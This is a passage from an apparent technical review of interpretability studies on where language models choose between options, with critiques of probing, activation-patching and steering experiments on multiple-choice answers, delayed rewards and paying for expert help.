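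In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to a middle layer to see which letter would score highest if processing stopped there. In four models with two to eight billion parameters, the ranking of the letters settled abruptly. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on commonsense questions stayed at chance until layer 25, where it jumped from 26% to 87%. They conclude that the model commits to its answer at this layer. But the logit lens reads only letters, so it would miss a pointer to the second option. In Olmo, patching already has an effect at layer 24, before the largest rises in the letter scores at layers 26 and 29. The abrupt change probably marks where the network converts its choice into a letter, and the choice itself could occur earlier.

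*MIB* tested the pointer account directly in Gemma-2-2B. Its method trains a rotation of the residual stream to find a small set of directions that, when patched, produce the answer expected under that account. With 16 directions, the method could isolate list position in the middle layers, first at the label of the correct option and then at the last token. It also isolated the letter at nearly every layer, but for this it used half of the residual stream's dimensions. A trained search over that many dimensions provides little evidence about where the network normally stores the letter.

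### The winner's position and its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice before the answer position. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 four-option school science questions from ARC-Easy and on 100 colour-copying questions, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The colour questions don't name the object, so the model can't answer from memory. Every prompt lists the options on separate lines and ends with "Answer: (", so that the next token is the letter.

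Their first probe reads the line break after each option and predicts whether that option is right. They trained it on science questions, where the right answer usually doesn't repeat a word from the question. Its accuracy rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer. Without retraining, it also separated the right colour from the wrong ones perfectly in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. So both models carry a general signal after each option of whether it fits the question.

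A second probe predicts which of the four options will win. Wong and colleagues applied it to the line break that ends the list and to each token of "Answer: (". At the line break, the probe could predict the winner from the middle layers, but less accurately from later ones. At the answer tokens, it predicted the winner poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

In these prompts the first option is always A, so a probe that predicts "A" may be detecting either the option's position in the list or its letter. To separate them, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but left the options in place, so that White, for example, might still be first on the list but labeled C. They then compared the trained probe's output on these prompts with both the winner's position and its letter. At the end of the list, the output matched the position in the middle layers but did not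 match the letter at any layer. Near the answer, it matched the letter rather than the position, with accuracy approaching 100% in the late layers. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model selects a winner right after reading the last option and finds its letter only when it is about to answer.

The test is good evidence that position is available early, but weaker evidence that the letter is not. Position and letter always agreed during training, so the probe could rely on whichever was easier to read and ignore the other. Its failure on shuffled prompts shows that it relied on position, but the letter could still be present along other directions. Ruling that out would require training a new probe on shuffled prompts to predict the letter.

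### Patching along one probe direction

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the signal after each option affects the answer. They used the same kind of one-direction patch that Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2. Their patch acts along the first probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1. It changes the recipient's state $h$ so that its score, $w^\top h$, equals the donor's. If the donor's score is 2.1 and the recipient's is −1.3, the patch adds $3.4\,w$ to the recipient's state, the smallest change that produces the donor's score.

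For example, a donor prompt might list white as A and grey as B, with white as the right answer. Wong and colleagues used two kinds of recipient prompt, and the right answer in both is "B". One swaps the letters, so white is still listed first but is labelled B. The other swaps the contents, so grey is listed first as A and white second as B.

The patch changes the line breaks after both options, and the options can be matched by label or by content. Matching by label copies the score from the donor's option A to the recipient's option A, even though one is white and the other grey. Matching by content copies the score from the donor's white option to the recipient's white option. The table gives the recovery for each combination and for copying the whole vector at the same places.

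| Difference between prompts | Matched by | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters exchanged | Label | 0.870 | 0.937 | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Letters exchanged | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| Contents exchanged | Label | 0.747 | 0.178 | 0.380 | 0.910 |
| Contents exchanged | Content | −0.281 | 0.702 | −0.003 | 0.713 |

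The one-direction patch works when matched by label but not when matched by content. Wong and colleagues infer that the signal is tied to the label and suggest that later attention may use it to link the winning option to its letter.

A simpler explanation is that the signal means only "this option is right", regardless of label. White is right in both prompts, so matching by content replaces each score with a similar one, and recovery should be near zero. Matching by label gives grey the high score that white had in the donor, and white the low score. The network should then select grey, whose letter in both recipients is "A", the donor's answer. A correctness score therefore predicts the whole pattern except the −0.281, which might arise because the score also depends somewhat on an option's place in the list.

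On this interpretation, the result directly tests the value-first account. The option's text stays the same, but changing how good it looks to the model at its line break, by an amount that occurred in a real run, closes most of the gap between the two answers in Llama and about 40% of it in Qwen. The value-steering experiments on Gemma did not include a test of this kind. The patch could still work through a normally dormant pathway, as other one-direction patches have, so it is worth checking whether removing the signal also changes the answer.

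### Where the letter joins the option

The whole-vector patches contain more than the score. When the letters are swapped and the patch matches options by content, the state after "(A) white" replaces the state after "(B) white". The text up to that point differs only in its letters, and white is the right answer in both prompts. Yet the patch recovers the donor's answer completely in Llama and closes 76% of the gap in Qwen. The state after white must already contain white's letter, or something that leads to it. Later tokens rely on that state even though the label token before white still represents "B".

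This changes the two-stage account. Llama seems to bind each letter to its option while processing the option, then do something closer to looking up the stored letter near the answer. Llama also differs from Chinchilla, where the letter heads attend to the labels themselves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe earlier work in which the last token of a linked group collects information about the whole group, and the line break after an option may do the same here.

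When the contents are exchanged and the patch matches by label, copying the whole vector in Llama recovers only 0.178, while copying one direction recovers 0.747. The low figure remains hard to explain. Wong and colleagues suggest that the full state of "white" conflicts with the surrounding text about grey. But the same conflict occurs when the letters are exchanged and the patch matches by label, and recovery there is 0.937. In Qwen, the corresponding patch has the highest recovery, 0.910, so the problem may be specific to Llama.

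### Is the early winner signal used?

The probe that predicts the winner has four sets of weights, one per option. To patch what it reads, Wong and colleagues copied the donor's state along all the directions these weights span:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h^{\text{recipient}} + P\,(h^{\text{donor}} - h^{\text{recipient}})$$

where $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and removes the rest. At the end of the list, where the winner's position is readable, this had almost no effect on the answer. It had almost none at "Answer" either. The effect began to grow at the colon and rose sharply at the final "(", where recovery exceeded 1. (They compute recovery from the score of the donor's letter alone, so a patch that raises the scores of all four letters would also count.)

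Wong and colleagues conclude that the early signal does not by itself determine the answer. Half of their evidence can't support this, because when the prompts differ only in their letters, the winner has the same list position in both, and patching a position signal replaces it with an identical one. Only the pairs with exchanged contents put the winner in different positions, so the result that needs explaining is that the patch failed on those pairs too.

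Using too few directions is unlikely to be the whole reason the patch at the end of the list failed. Wong and colleagues raise this possible limitation for their own patch, but it worked with one direction, while the patch at the end of the list failed with more available. The directions might have been the wrong ones, since a probe finds directions that are easy to read and the network may use others.

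The patch may also have changed too few tokens. It left the recipient's scores intact at the line breaks after the earlier options, so the model could still use them at later tokens to compute the recipient's original winner. The one-direction patch changed the scores of both exchanged options, so it left much less of the original evidence in place.

Two other studies suggest that later tokens do read signals at the individual options. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-70B to find an item of a given type in a list, such as a fruit. When the question followed the list, a few heads at the end of the prompt encoded "is this a fruit?" and attended to the matching item. Replacing these heads' queries with those from a prompt that asked for another type, such as a vehicle, made the model pick the item matching the new question 86%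 of the time. This patch worked poorly when the question came before the list. They found that the model then checks each item as it reads it and stores the result at the item. Multiple-choice questions and forced choices usually put the question first, so the model could use this method there too. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that it can't be the only method.

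Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, added a misleading passage to factual questions, which made models change to a wrong answer. They replaced each component's output with its output from a run without the passage and found that a few attention heads accounted for most of the change. In a Llama-3 model, the most important head was in layer 17. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and a one-dimensional signal at the option tokens largely controls where they attend. Changing that signal changed the answer. Sun and colleagues found the same kind of heads in Qwen, Olmo and Gemma models. The heads perform the collecting step that the value-first account requires, though here the signal concerns which answer is correct. The letters always ran from A to D, so the heads could be copying either a letter or a list position.

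The patch therefore most likely failed because the answer tokens collect information from the separate options, and the winner signal at the end of the list is a spare copy or a by-product. A better test would patch the whole vector at that line break, across several layers and with exchanged contents. In Gemma-3-27B, whole-vector patches at a token after both tasks changed more than half of the choices. That was a larger model and a different kind of token, but the result shows why the failure of a narrow patch in Llama and Qwen is only weak evidence that the signal is unused.

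### From correct answers to preferred options

A model that answers with a letter has to find the letter for its chosen option, whether it chose that option because it is true or because it is attractive, so this step should be almost the same in both cases. In Gemma-3-27B, most choices still flipped when the donor and recipient used different labels, as we would expect if the patch carried a pointer to the option's position in the list. A patch that works only in the last layers at the answer position is therefore weak evidence about preferences, because it may have moved only the letter.

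It is less clear that models evaluate the options in the same way. In the colour task, white is right whatever the other colours are, so the network can identify it as right without comparing it with them. The lighthouse story isn't a right answer in this sense. The model chooses it over the proof but might choose a third task over it, and both may be attractive. A forced choice between tasks therefore requires a comparison that many exam questions don't, and an experiment on exam questions can miss that step.

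Correct answers also make it hard to tell an evaluation from a decision. When a model usually answers correctly, a probe for "this option is right" will also predict "the model is about to choose this option". Wong and colleagues describe the target of their first probe in both ways. Studying the questions that the models got wrong would help, because the right option and the chosen option then differ. Preferences have no answer key, so researchers have to infer the utilities from the choices.

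The prompts also differ. In the experiments on Llama and Qwen, "Answer: (" directly follows the options, while a forced choice in a chat format has an instruction and the turn boundary between the options and the answer. Those extra tokens give the network more positions where it can store a choice before it outputs the letter.

Many preferences are weak, so biases in naming have more influence. Wong and colleagues cite several studies that found models favour particular labels, such as "A". GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car. This could reflect a bias toward the first slot, which would affect the choice, or toward the letter, which would affect only the naming. Swapping the letters while leaving the options in place would separate the two. If GPT-4o still answered "A", which would now label the second option, the bias would be toward the letter.

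## Choices that depend on stated delays and costs

Swapping one task for another changes more than the value of the option. Using stated numbers largely avoids this problem. In an offer of 20,000 dollars in 6 months, an experimenter can change only the 6 to a 9, and a formula predicts which way the choice should move. An experimenter can also add or remove a deadline without changing either offer. Researchers have patched models on prompts that offer money at different times and on prompts that let the model pay for an expert's help.

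### The value of a delayed reward

Economists call the choice between a smaller early reward and a larger late one an intertemporal choice. The usual model multiplies each reward $r$ by a weight $\lambda(t)$ that shrinks as the delay $t$ grows, and predicts that the option with the higher value wins. For people, a common form of the weight is hyperbolic:

$$V = \lambda(t)\,r, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

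The discount rate $k$ measures impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, cites a rate of about 0.013 per day for a human control group. At that rate, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 72 dollars now.

To estimate $k$, one varies a reward until the choice switches. In an exchange printed in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model predicts that people will take 20 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but may wait if the earlier amount drops to 18 cents. Anyone who waits for the 20 cents rather than taking the 18 has a $k$ below about 0.0055.

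The formula doesn't describe Qwen3-4B very well and is useful mainly for predicting the direction of an effect. On a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated the model's $k$ at 0.0025. At that rate, 20,000 dollars in 6 months is worth about 13,800 dollars now and 100,000 dollars in 10 years about 9,900, so the model should take the early money, but it took the late money 97% of the time. The questionnaire covers much shorter delays, which may explain some of the mismatch. But when the researchers searched for the exact amount at which each questionnaire answer switched, the median $k$ was 0.018, about seven times the first estimate.

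### One pair of prompts, with and without a deadline

The patching experiments used a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers numbered 0 to 35. In the worked example, the model plays the head of a household and chooses between two investments. Option a) pays $20,000 in 6 months, and option b) pays $500,000 in 10 years.

The recipient prompt has 142 tokens and no deadline, and the model picks b). The donor prompt adds a 24-token sentence telling the model to choose whatever brings the greatest benefit within 8 months. The model then picks a), the only option that pays out in time.

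Impatience alone could not cause this switch under the hyperbolic formula. The late reward is 25 times as large and 20 times as far away, so its value is at least 1.25 times that of the early one at any $k$. The deadline must exclude the late reward, as if $\lambda$ fell to zero after 8 months.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token before the letter. The model first writes "I choose:", so this answer position comes a few tokens after the turn boundary. Recovery climbed from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1.0 at layer 24. Recovery at that token has to reach 1 by the last layer, so the useful result is how early it does so. Two thirds of the way through the network, the answer position already holds everything the remaining layers need to produce the donor's letter. (Another appendix puts recovery for the same pair at about 0.5 by layer 19, so it is unclear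 where the climb begins.)

They also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The exponential of $H$ gives the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among. In the middle of the climb, at layers 22 and 23, entropy peaked at about 1.4, or four tokens. They interpret the peak as genuine uncertainty between the old answer and the new one.

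But an even split between "a" and "b" would give an entropy of only 0.69, equivalent to two equally likely tokens. At the peak, the patched model must have put substantial probability on tokens other than these two letters, so the patch probably also disturbed the answer format. When the patch went the other way, from the prompt without a deadline into the one with it, entropy peaked at about 0.7, which is what an even split would produce.

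### Where the deadline matters in the prompt

To find which tokens mattered, Rios-Sialer and colleagues fixed the layer and patched one token position at a time. Copying from the prompt without a deadline into the one with it had the most effect at tokens 83 to 106, which make up the deadline sentence, especially around the words for "8 months". Copying in the opposite direction had its effect at roughly tokens 130 to 140, where the model writes its choice. Attention outputs mattered almost only in this second region. The researchers conclude that the network stores the deadline where it appears and retrieves it when the model chooses.

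That is plausible, but some of the pattern follows from the prompts themselves. The prompt without a deadline has no deadline tokens to overwrite, so copying into it could hardly work there. To align prompts of different lengths, the researchers matched section headings and interpolated between them, which pairs the deadline sentence with part of a later instruction. The second region includes both the turn boundary and "I choose:", so the result doesn't show which of these tokens matters.

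A more serious limit is that both investments come before the deadline in the prompt, so the states at their tokens are identical in the two runs and patching them cannot change anything. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the option tokens hold a value, only how the network combines a later condition with whatever those tokens contain. If the deadline came first, the states at the investment tokens could differ, and the same patches would test whether the model evaluates each investment as it reads it.

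### Attention at layer 24

The larger experiment used 71 pairs of prompts. In 57 of them both prompts had a deadline, in ten neither did, and in only four did just one prompt have a deadline, as in the worked example. This time Rios-Sialer and colleagues replaced the output of a single attention layer or MLP. Attention at layer 24 had the largest effect, closing about 56% of the gap between the two answers in one direction. Attention at layer 21 and the MLPs at layers 35 and 31 came next. The top attention layers had much less effect in the other direction, as we would expect if several components have to change together before the answer changes.

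A second method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of each patch without running it. It multiplies the difference between the donor and recipient activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that activation. The version used here averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the two inputs:

$$s = \left(z^{\text{donor}} - z^{\text{recipient}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\bigg|_{x_j}$$

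Here $z$ is the activation of one component, $L$ is the score of an answer and $x_j$ is the input at step $j$. The researchers applied the formula to the investment prompts and to short questions with no amounts of money, such as whether innovation should aim for products this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years. On the short questions, the estimated effects were concentrated in layers 21 to 35 and peaked at layer 24. Even the component with the largest estimated effect accounted for less than 1% of the total, so the researchers use these estimates to decide where to look, not to explain how the mechanism works.

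Together with probes, these methods "converge" on layers 17 to 35. That range covers 19 of the 36 layers, including the last, so this result shows little more than that the second half of the network matters. The agreement on attention at layer 24 is more specific.

However, that layer may have little to do with preferences. In another experiment, the model had to classify goals, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term. There were no rewards to compare, yet attention at layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention layer. At the last token, recovery rose from below 10% to about 80% across layers 20 to 27, close to the range in the investment example. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks may share only a way of reading out decisions. Patching the same layer on questions unrelated to time would show how general its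 role is.

The ten pairs without deadlines come closest to testing an ordinary preference, because only the offers can differ. In these pairs, attention at layers 21 and 22 mattered and the MLPs contributed little. The late MLPs may therefore be processing the deadline rather than helping the model choose between rewards, although ten pairs is a small sample.

### From a deadline to a choice at the turn boundary

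To see what information the turn boundary contains, Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded activations on 4,588 prompts with deadlines from one second to five centuries. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. At the end-of-turn token, the prompts were ordered by deadline, but those where the model chose the earlier reward overlapped with those where it chose the later one. These two groups separated over the next three tokens and were clearly apart by the token that names the assistant's role.

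They conclude that attention converts the deadline into a choice across these tokens. If so, Qwen reaches its choice slightly later than Gemma-3-27B, where patching the end-of-turn token was enough to change most choices.

The overlap at the end-of-turn token is only weak evidence that the choice is absent there, because the choice could lie along a direction with less variation. For example, on questions without explicit time words in the same paper, short-term and long-term answers did not separate along the two main directions of variation, but a probe told them apart with 99.2% accuracy.

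The separation at later tokens is also hard to interpret. At the newline after the role token, the two groups were already apart at layer 0, after only one attention step. The network is very unlikely to have compared two investments against a deadline by then. The clusters probably reflect something simpler that correlates with the choice, such as the wording of the deadline. Patching each boundary token separately would show which ones affect the answer.

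### The same depth in nine models

The patching experiment also covered nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the answer position, recovery from residual-stream patches passed 50% at about 65% to 70% of each network's depth and reached 100% by about 80%. These relative depths varied little between models, although the layer numbers differed. The end-of-turn patch in Gemma-3-27B worked earlier, at about 45% to 55% of the model's depth, which makes sense because the model still has to use that token's information at later positions.

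Patching attention was most effective at 60% to 70% depth in all nine models. But the highest recovery from patching any single attention layer fell from around 0.9 in the smallest models to between 0.18 and 0.30 in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the computation over more components.

The trend with size is less certain than the agreement on depth. The smallest models' outputs barely differed between some donor prompts and their recipients, and dividing by such small differences can inflate recovery. These models also had the highest peaks, so the fall from 0.9 could be partly an artefact. All nine models are from the Qwen3 family, so the shared depth may reflect how that family is built and trained.

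### Reading at layer 26 and steering earlier

Probes distinguishing short-term from long-term answers were most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The researchers built the steering vector by subtracting the average activation for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones at layer 26. They then added the vector at every token and measured the difference between the two answers in average log-probability per token. Strong steering at layer 22 raised this difference from 0.17 to 1.39.

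Both peaks are broader than these layer numbers suggest. The probe's 99.2% accuracy appears to mean one mistake in 120 test examples, and accuracy was already above 95% from about layer 17. The effect of steering also declined gradually. At a moderate strength, steering raised the score by 0.51 at layer 22 and 0.23 at layer 26. It worked about as well at layer 19, the earliest layer tested, as at layer 22, so the useful range may start well before layer 19. The results support the view that edits become less effective in later layers, but they don't show where steering begins to work.

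Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a test that varied the rewards themselves. They asked Qwen3-32B to advise a user who could take one sum now or another after a delay. The later sum was 1 to 100 times as large and the delay ran from an hour to ten years. From the answers they calculated an indifference multiplier $m^*$, the factor by which the later sum must exceed the immediate one before the model recommends waiting. With this range of sums, their method reduces to

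$$m^* = 100^{A}$$

where $A$ is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model recommends the immediate sum.

Without steering, the multiplier averaged 2.67. Steering toward short-term answers at layer 40 of 64 raised it to 8.34, and steering toward long-term answers lowered it to 1.12. Steering worked broadly across layers 24 to 48, while random directions of the same length had smaller and inconsistent effects.

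Mráz and Shenk added the vector only at the last token of the prompt and the tokens the model generated, after the model had processed both offers. The trade-off between money and time can therefore still be adjusted at that stage. But their strongest steering vector was 36% to 63% as long as a typical residual vector, compared with 6% for steering Gemma at the option tokens. The vector may also have made words such as "now" more likely without changing how the model valued the delay. The effect was largest at long delays, which looks like a change in discounting. But a general push toward "now" or "later" could produce a similar pattern if the multiplier at short delays was already close to its minimum of 1.

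### Deadlines that the model does not follow

The deadline experiments depend on the model responding to the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with 960 investment prompts, each offering $20,000 in 6 months or a larger sum in 10 years. They presented the two options in both orders and counted how often the model gave the same answer.

| Deadline | Same answer in both orders | Chose the late reward |
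|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 96% |
| 6 months | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 47% |
| 2 years | 0% | 50% |
| 5 years | 6% | 53% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

With a deadline of one to five years, only the early reward can arrive in time. The model still chose the late reward about half the time, because it almost always took whichever option was listed first. It did well with deadlines of 6 months and 10 years, but each of these equals the delay of one option, so the model could answer correctly just by matching the numbers. The size of the late reward hardly affected its choices.

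This makes the worked pair hard to interpret, because its 8-month deadline lies between 6 months, where order had no effect on the model's choice, and 1 year, where order determined nearly every choice. Option a) was both the reward that met the deadline and the first option listed. The deadline may have led the model to reject the late reward or to default to the first option, and recovery would look the same in either case. An example elsewhere in the paper, apparently of the same 8-month prompt, shows the model answering b). Running the pair with the investments in the opposite order would distinguish these explanations.

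### Paying for an expert's answer

A deadline changes which rewards can arrive in time, but not the rewards themselves. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, instead varied the cost of one option directly. Models either answered a multiple-choice question themselves or passed it to an expert. A correct answer from either source earned one point, but consulting the expert cost a fixed fee $c$ and a waiting cost $w$. With confidence $z$ in its own answer and an expert of accuracy $a$, a model that maximises its expected score should ask for help when

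$$z < a - c - w$$

For example, a model that is 60% confident should consult an expert who is right 80% of the time if the total cost is 0.1, because asking is worth 0.7 points on average and answering by itself is worth 0.6. If the cost is 0.3, the model should answer by itself, because asking is worth only 0.5.

At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored worse than a wrong answer from the model itself. All seven models in the main experiment still asked for help, in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. Raising the waiting cost from zero to 0.1 points made four of them ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

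In tests with numbers alone, the models picked the larger of two numbers 98.5% to 100% of the time. When they had to use the accuracies and the cost to pick the action with the higher expected score, they were right on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always choosing the same action would give 50%. Supplying both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. So these models can usually compare two values they are given, but often fail to work the values out from the stated quantities.

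Stating the expected score of consulting in the prompt did not solve the problem in the full task. Introducing a small cost still made all seven models consult more often. In the three models that You and colleagues tested further, stating the expected score also made the models' own answers less accurate.

### Patching the cost

You and colleagues patched Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-4-E4B on 512 science questions. They copied the residual stream between two versions of a prompt with the same question but different terms, either at the number that states the cost or at the response position, the last token of the prompt. They measured the decision margin

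$$m = \log P(\text{ask}) - \max_j \log P(\text{answer } j)$$

which is positive when the model would rather ask than give any of the four answers. From the change in this margin they subtracted the change caused by a random perturbation of the same length. They chose one layer for each position on separate questions before running the main test, so they could not pick whichever layer happened to give the best result.

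There were 36 comparisons, covering three models, two positions (the cost number and the response position), three changes to the terms and two sets of wording. In 18 of them, patching had a significant effect in the predicted direction both ways. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, patching either position reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. In all three models, patching the response position reproduced the effect of describing the cost as a wait, but patching the cost number did not.

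Patching the cost number worked, which is partly unsurprising because the number differs between the prompts and patching it early enough amounts to editing the text. The result at the response position is more informative, although the patched layers could be as late as 90% of the way through the network, where the state may already contain the answer. Patching the waiting description probably failed because the description's effect passes through other words in the prompt.

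The effect at the cost number also doesn't seem to reflect the value of asking for help. On these questions, introducing a cost of 0.1 made Qwen3-4B ask 5.0 percentage points more often and SmolLM3-3B 1.2 points more often, whereas a signal for the value of asking should have made both models ask less often. The copied states seem to contain something else that affects the choice, perhaps an association between any mention of a cost and the expert being worth consulting. Patching can therefore identify a cause of a choice at an option's own tokens without identifying a representation of how good the option is.

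The last 18 of Gemma-4-E4B's 42 layers reuse attention keys and values computed by earlier layers. In those layers, later tokens can still attend to the cost or an option, but they can't receive anything that layer 23 or any later layer wrote there. Anything the model computes at the cost or option tokens must therefore be in place by about the middle of the network to affect later tokens.

A better test of value would use prompts with different numbers but equal expected scores. Raising the expert's accuracy and the cost by the same amount leaves the expected score of asking unchanged, yet one such change made Qwen3-4B ask 7.6 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning brought choices much closer to the best expected score, but it also made the models more likely to choose differently between offers of equal value. Patching the cost and accuracy tokens between two such offers would leave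 the choice unchanged if their states contained only the value of asking, so any shift would have to come from how the prompt presented the numbers.

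## Where the options are compared

Language models can pick the larger of two stated numbers almost every time. A choice between the story and the proof includes no numbers, so the model has to produce both values itself and bring them together somewhere. Experiments have not yet identified the components that do this, but token order narrows the search and lets us derive different predictions from the three accounts of choice.

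### What token order allows

The vector that enters the first layer at position $t$ depends only on the token there. Each layer then adds something that it computes from position $t$ and the positions before it. So if the vectors below a layer depend only on tokens up to their own position, the vectors above it do too, and repeating this step through the network gives

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

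where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens up to position $t$ and $F_\ell$ stands for all the computation up to layer $\ell$. The vectors at the story's tokens are therefore the same whatever the second option is. A result such as "the story is better" changes with both options, so it can exist only at the second option's tokens or later.

A state at the first option can still predict the choice. Suppose each prompt draws two tasks at random from one pool, and the model always picks the one with the higher utility. If we guess that it will pick the first task when that task's utility is above the pool's median, and the second task otherwise, we will be right 75% of the time. A probe at the first option could therefore reach 75% accuracy before the network has processed the second task.

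Some evidence suggests that information about one option is carried forward to the next. Wong and colleagues examined the main directions of variation in Llama-3.2-3B's states at the label tokens, using questions about colours. The states at "C" separated by whether option B was right, most clearly in the middle layers. They call this a possible "winner-so-far" signal. It can't yet reflect a comparison with option C, because that option's text comes after its label. They also did not test the signal by patching it. However, comparing the options while reading them would require such a signal.

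### What each account predicts

On the compare-on-reading account, the first option affects the answer through the second option's tokens. On the other two accounts, information from each option reaches later tokens directly. The table lists interventions that distinguish these accounts. In the first row, "held fixed" means we keep the second option's tokens in their original state at every layer, so the change at the first option cannot affect them.

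| Intervention | Value-first | Compare-on-reading | Late evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the value at the first option, second option held fixed | Choice changes | No effect | Little effect |
| Copy the second option's state from a run with a duller first option | No effect | Choice changes | No effect |
| Block attention from the second option to the first | No effect | Choice disrupted | No effect |
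| Block attention from later tokens to the first option | Choice disrupted | Little effect | Choice disrupted |

The second row has no counterpart for the first option. Copying the story's state from a run with a different second option should change nothing on any account, because the two states are identical, so any change would indicate a bug. The second row can't rule out that the proof's tokens just hold a copy of the first option's description.

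Whole-vector patches should also stop working at different layers for the two options. If attention moves the first option's value to the second option's tokens around layer 20, a patch to the first option has to be made before that layer. A patch to the second option can be made later, until the result has moved to other tokens. On the value-first account, both patches should stop working at about the same layer.

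An easy first test would be to split the single-task steering trials of Gilg and colleagues by slot, since they pooled the two. A stronger effect in the second slot would favour compare-on-reading. Equal effects would not rule it out, because steering the first option's value would still affect the comparison if applied early enough.

### A linear probe does the subtraction itself

It might seem easier to train a probe on the difference between two options and see whether it beats a probe that scores them separately. For a linear probe, these are the same thing:

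$$w^\top(h_X - h_Y) = w^\top h_X - w^\top h_Y$$

The left side looks like a comparison, but the right side is one score for each option, followed by a subtraction. Such a probe can't represent a preference that exists only between options. If $s(X,Y)$ is the score of X against Y, then

$$s(X,Y) + s(Y,Z) + s(Z,X) = 0$$

because every term cancels. All three scores can't be positive, so no linear probe of this kind can represent rock-paper-scissors, where each hand beats one of the others and none has a value of its own.

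*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) withdraws an earlier claim that the model it studied stores preference as a comparison. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it pairs of replies from a public dataset, where a person had preferred one reply in each pair, and tested whether probes could tell which one. The first version of the paper based its claim on reported scores of 84.5% for a probe on differences and 21.75% for a probe on single replies.

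Both figures came from a faulty split of the data. The difference probe's test set contained exact mirror images of its training examples, and the single-reply probe's training set often contained the other reply from a test pair, with the opposite label. Splitting by pair and keeping the end of each conversation, where the replies differ, gave 61.5% for the difference probe. The single-reply probe reached 60.8% when Kirin used its scores to rank the same pairs. The gap between the two probes is within the margin of error.

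Nonlinear readers can in principle tell the two possibilities apart. Kirin trained one small network to score each reply separately and another to read both replies together, including the product of their activations. The first reached 64.9% and the second 65.6%. The interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which Kirin counts as unresolved under a rule fixed before the test. Two secondary comparisons showed no advantage for reading the replies together.

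The study tests whether preference is easier to extract from the model's states for two replies together. Even a clear advantage would not have shown whether or where Ouro compares two options in one prompt, because the model read each reply in a separate run and its state for one couldn't depend on the other. The labels were also a person's preferences, not the model's.

Putting both options in one prompt doesn't rescue the linear probe. Suppose the state at the end of the list keeps the story's utility $u_1$ along one direction $a_1$ and the proof's utility $u_2$ along a perpendicular direction $a_2$, each of length 1:

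$$h = u_1 a_1 + u_2 a_2, \qquad (a_1 - a_2)^\top h = u_1 - u_2$$

With utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a probe with weights $a_1 - a_2$ outputs 0.6 and correctly predicts the story, but the network has only stored the two numbers, and the probe has done the subtraction. A probe that chooses among four options by taking the highest of four linear scores also does the comparison itself. Wong and colleagues can read the winner's list position right after the last option, but the state at that point might hold either a finished choice or four separate scores.

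A probe for the sum of the two utilities would help a little in telling whether the network has already compared the options. If the state keeps both values, the sum should be as easy to read as the difference. If the difference is easy to read but the sum is barely readable, the network has probably already done the subtraction. If both are easy to read, we can't tell whether the comparison has happened, because a network can compare two values and still keep them.

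### Attention can make the comparison

The network may never write down a result like "the story is better" at all. Suppose an attention head at a later token gives the story a score $s_1$ and the proof a score $s_2$ before the softmax. The ratio of its attention weights is

$$\frac{A_1}{A_2} = e^{\,s_1 - s_2}$$

since the scores of all other tokens cancel. Scores of 3 and 1 would put about 7.4 times as much attention on the story. The head then copies mostly what is stored at the story's tokens, which could include its letter or its place in the list. In this case the softmax makes the comparison, and the residual stream receives only the winner's label. A search for a "which is better" direction would miss it.

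Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found something like this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split activations into features, which are directions that each tend to stand for one thing, and wrote a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of features:

$$q \cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j\right)$$

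Here $f_i$ is a feature at the attending token, $g_j$ is a feature at the token it attends to, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their strengths, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the head's attention score.

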